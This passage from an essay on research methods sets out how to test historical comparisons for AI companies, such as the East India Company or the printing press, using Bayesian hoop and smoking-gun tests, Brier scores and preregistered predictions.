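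| Passes only the hoop test | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| Fails both | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.08 |

Someone who treated the two passes as separate evidence would multiply their likelihood ratios and get 0.91 instead of 0.87. The error is small here, but it grows quickly when a test has ten overlapping indicators.

Starting from a prior of 0.40, the most likely result, with a 60 per cent chance, is that the companies pass only the hoop test. This is also the least informative result, because it would raise the probability only to 0.43 after more than two years of work. A higher threshold for the hoop test would make a pass more informative but a failure less so, because more genuine company-states would also fail.

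Supporters of each comparison can also register forecasts and have them scored. The *Brier score* is the squared difference between the probability someone gave and what happened, counted as 1 for yes and 0 for no, so lower is better. Suppose the company-state supporter gives the chances above, 0.95 for the hoop test and 0.30 for the other test, while the supplier's supporter gives 0.60 and 0.03. If the companies fail both tests, the company-state supporter's scores add up to 0.95² + 0.30², or 0.99, and the supplier's supporter's add up to 0.60² + 0.03², or 0.36. If the companies pass only the hoop test, the company-state supporter does slightly better, with 0.09 against 0.16. Two forecasts are too few to show who has the better judgement, but the scores become informative over a few dozen.

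A document shows what a company chose to say, which may not be what its leaders believe. Fairfield and Charman illustrate the problem with a presidential adviser who says that Congress passed a pension reform because the president appealed to the public. The adviser might well say the same thing if the president's chief of staff had bribed Congress. A company that privately thought itself above governments would also have good reasons not to write that down, and its lawyers would probably remove any such statement. A true company-state therefore has only a 0.30 chance of passing the smoking-gun test, so failing the test is only weak evidence that a company isn't one.

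### A sketch of another test: open-weight models and norms

The comparison between open-weight models and printing presses needs a different test. Its supporters expect access to these models to weaken AI companies' control over norms, the rules that organisations set for what AI may do. A rival explanation is that organisations switch to open-weight models to save money and keep copying the big companies' rules because writing their own takes work. The English Reformation suggests that government rules could instead replace the companies' rules.

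Researchers could collect the written AI policies of universities, newspapers and hospitals before some of them switch to open-weight models and again two years later. They would measure the share of each organisation's rules that follow a closed-model company's usage policy. The printing-press comparison would pass if that share fell by at least 15 percentage points more among organisations that switched than among similar ones that did not. Coders would also record where the replacement rules came from, because the English version would be the better guide if most came from governments.

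The main difficulty is that organisations that already dislike a company's rules are more likely to leave it. Rubin had the same problem because printing presses appeared in particular kinds of city. A sudden loss of access helps because it forces people to switch regardless of what they think of the rules. Developers in India lost access to two models in June 2026, when Anthropic suspended them on the American government's orders. Some presumably moved to open-weight models and others to another closed one, and researchers could compare both groups with developers elsewhere who kept their access.

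This event could provide a fair test even though it is in the past. Fairfield and Charman define new evidence as whatever the researcher did not know when devising the hypothesis, even if it is decades old. Someone who has not seen how the Indian developers' policies changed can therefore register a prediction about them. Similarly, a historian could test a claim about the medieval Church on diocesan records that nobody has yet examined for that purpose.

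### How tests go wrong

Fairfield and Charman's best argument against registration is that indicators chosen in advance turn out to be vague. They discuss a proposed test of whether a government cut taxes for Keynesian reasons, meaning to raise demand, in which the indicator was a "prominent mention" of Keynesian stimulus in cabinet records. A finance minister who defended the cut in those terms would satisfy it, but so would one whose mention of the idea set off a round of jokes about Keynesian economics, even though the jokes would be evidence against the hypothesis. They argue that more detail in the plan would not solve this, because something the plan didn't anticipate can always happen.

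This is a good reason not to count keywords, but a weaker objection to a test in which people judge the meaning of whole paragraphs. The plan can also include a separate heading where the judge describes important evidence that nobody foresaw, so that readers can weigh it knowing it was not part of the prediction.

Fairfield and Charman also worry that someone who has listed the favourable evidence in advance will look harder for it. Using a fixed list of documents and blind coders mostly prevents this. Fairfield and Charman add that registration won't stop a scholar who is willing to cheat. That is true, but it still helps honest scholars, who can forget what they originally expected.

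If the companies fail the hoop test, a supporter might say that the East India Company changed its view of itself through wars and peace treaties, and that AI companies have not yet had to sign such treaties. That may be correct, but it adds a scope condition that the supporter could have stated at the start. Anyone may revise a comparison after it fails, as long as the failure still counts against the original version and the revised version is put to a new test.

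A false comparison has a 3 per cent chance of passing the smoking-gun test. If 20 writers each try a different false comparison, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.97^20, or about 46 per cent. Any writer whose comparison passes will publish an article, and the others probably won't. A public register lets readers see how many comparisons people tried, but only if everyone registers before knowing the result.

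Publishing a test can change the behaviour it is meant to measure. AI companies' lawyers could read it and remove the telling phrases, and the company-state comparison would fail although nothing else had changed. A forecast that companies will defy governments could also frighten legislators into acting before the companies do. One precaution is to keep the exact wording secret and publish only its cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the text that would change if anyone altered a word. But someone could publish hashes of ten different predictions and later reveal only the successful one, so a journal or archive should hold the full text from the start. Secrecy also prevents critics from improving the plan. For the authority test, open publication is probably better, because a company is unlikely to rewrite its court filings to influence an academic study.

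### The objection that unique events cannot be tested

A unique event can have a probability if we define probability as *Bayesians* do, as the degree of belief that the available information justifies. A jury can judge in this sense how likely it is that a particular person committed a particular murder. *Frequentists* define probability as the share of times something would happen in an endless series of trials. Under that definition, a sceptic may soundly object that advanced AI will arrive only once, so we can neither repeat the event nor give it a probability, since there is no endless series of AI companies.

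Another problem with the objection is that a unique event contains many smaller ones. The rise of AI companies happens once, but it produces thousands of documents, contracts and court cases, and rival comparisons lead us to expect different things of them. The authority test uses three years of text from five companies, so it doesn't need the rise of AI companies to happen again.

The sceptic is right that nobody can check the guessed likelihoods against a long record. Fairfield and Charman want people with the same information to assign the same probabilities, but they concede that this kind of research unavoidably involves some arbitrariness. In *A Seminal Achievement*, a review of their later book, Bennett (2022) responds with the political scientist Macartan Humphreys's remark that Bayesian analysis makes transparent the judgements people had to make anyway. A historian who calls a parallel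 "striking" has also judged that the parallel would be unlikely if the comparison were wrong. Writing that probability as 0.03 gives critics a specific figure to dispute, though it doesn't make the judgement more accurate.

### Dropping, narrowing or keeping the comparison

The plan should include what its author will do after each possible result, because people are good at finding reasons to keep a comparison they like.

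The comparison is no longer worth using as a forecast if it fails a hoop test that its supporters accepted beforehand and the probability stays low under every reasonable guess. In the authority test, failure leaves a probability of 0.08, or 0.25 under the most generous guess in the table. To keep forecasting from the comparison, someone would have to argue that genuine company-states fail the test even more often than that guess assumes. The term "company-state" could still describe the East India Company, and people could still draw on its history for ideas about how to supervise a powerful firm.

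A comparison that fails in general but succeeds where its scope condition holds is worth narrowing. For example, if claims to authority rise only at one company, and the government cannot replace that company's model, the author can restrict the comparison to companies in that position. The author then needs to test the narrower version on companies or years other than those that prompted the change. Someone who has narrowed a comparison twice without one successful prediction should drop it.

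If the companies pass only the hoop test, the author should keep the same confidence in the comparison, because a rise from 0.40 to 0.43 is too small to cite as support and would disappear with slightly different guesses. The author should then look for a test where the rival explanations predict more sharply different results, such as what a company does when a court orders it to hand over a model.

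Passing the smoking-gun test justifies keeping only the part of the comparison that the test covered. A pass would be good evidence that AI companies had begun to claim authority in their own right. It would not show that governments will respond by taking them over, as Britain eventually took over the East India Company's territories. That forecast needs its own mechanism, rival hypothesis and registered test.
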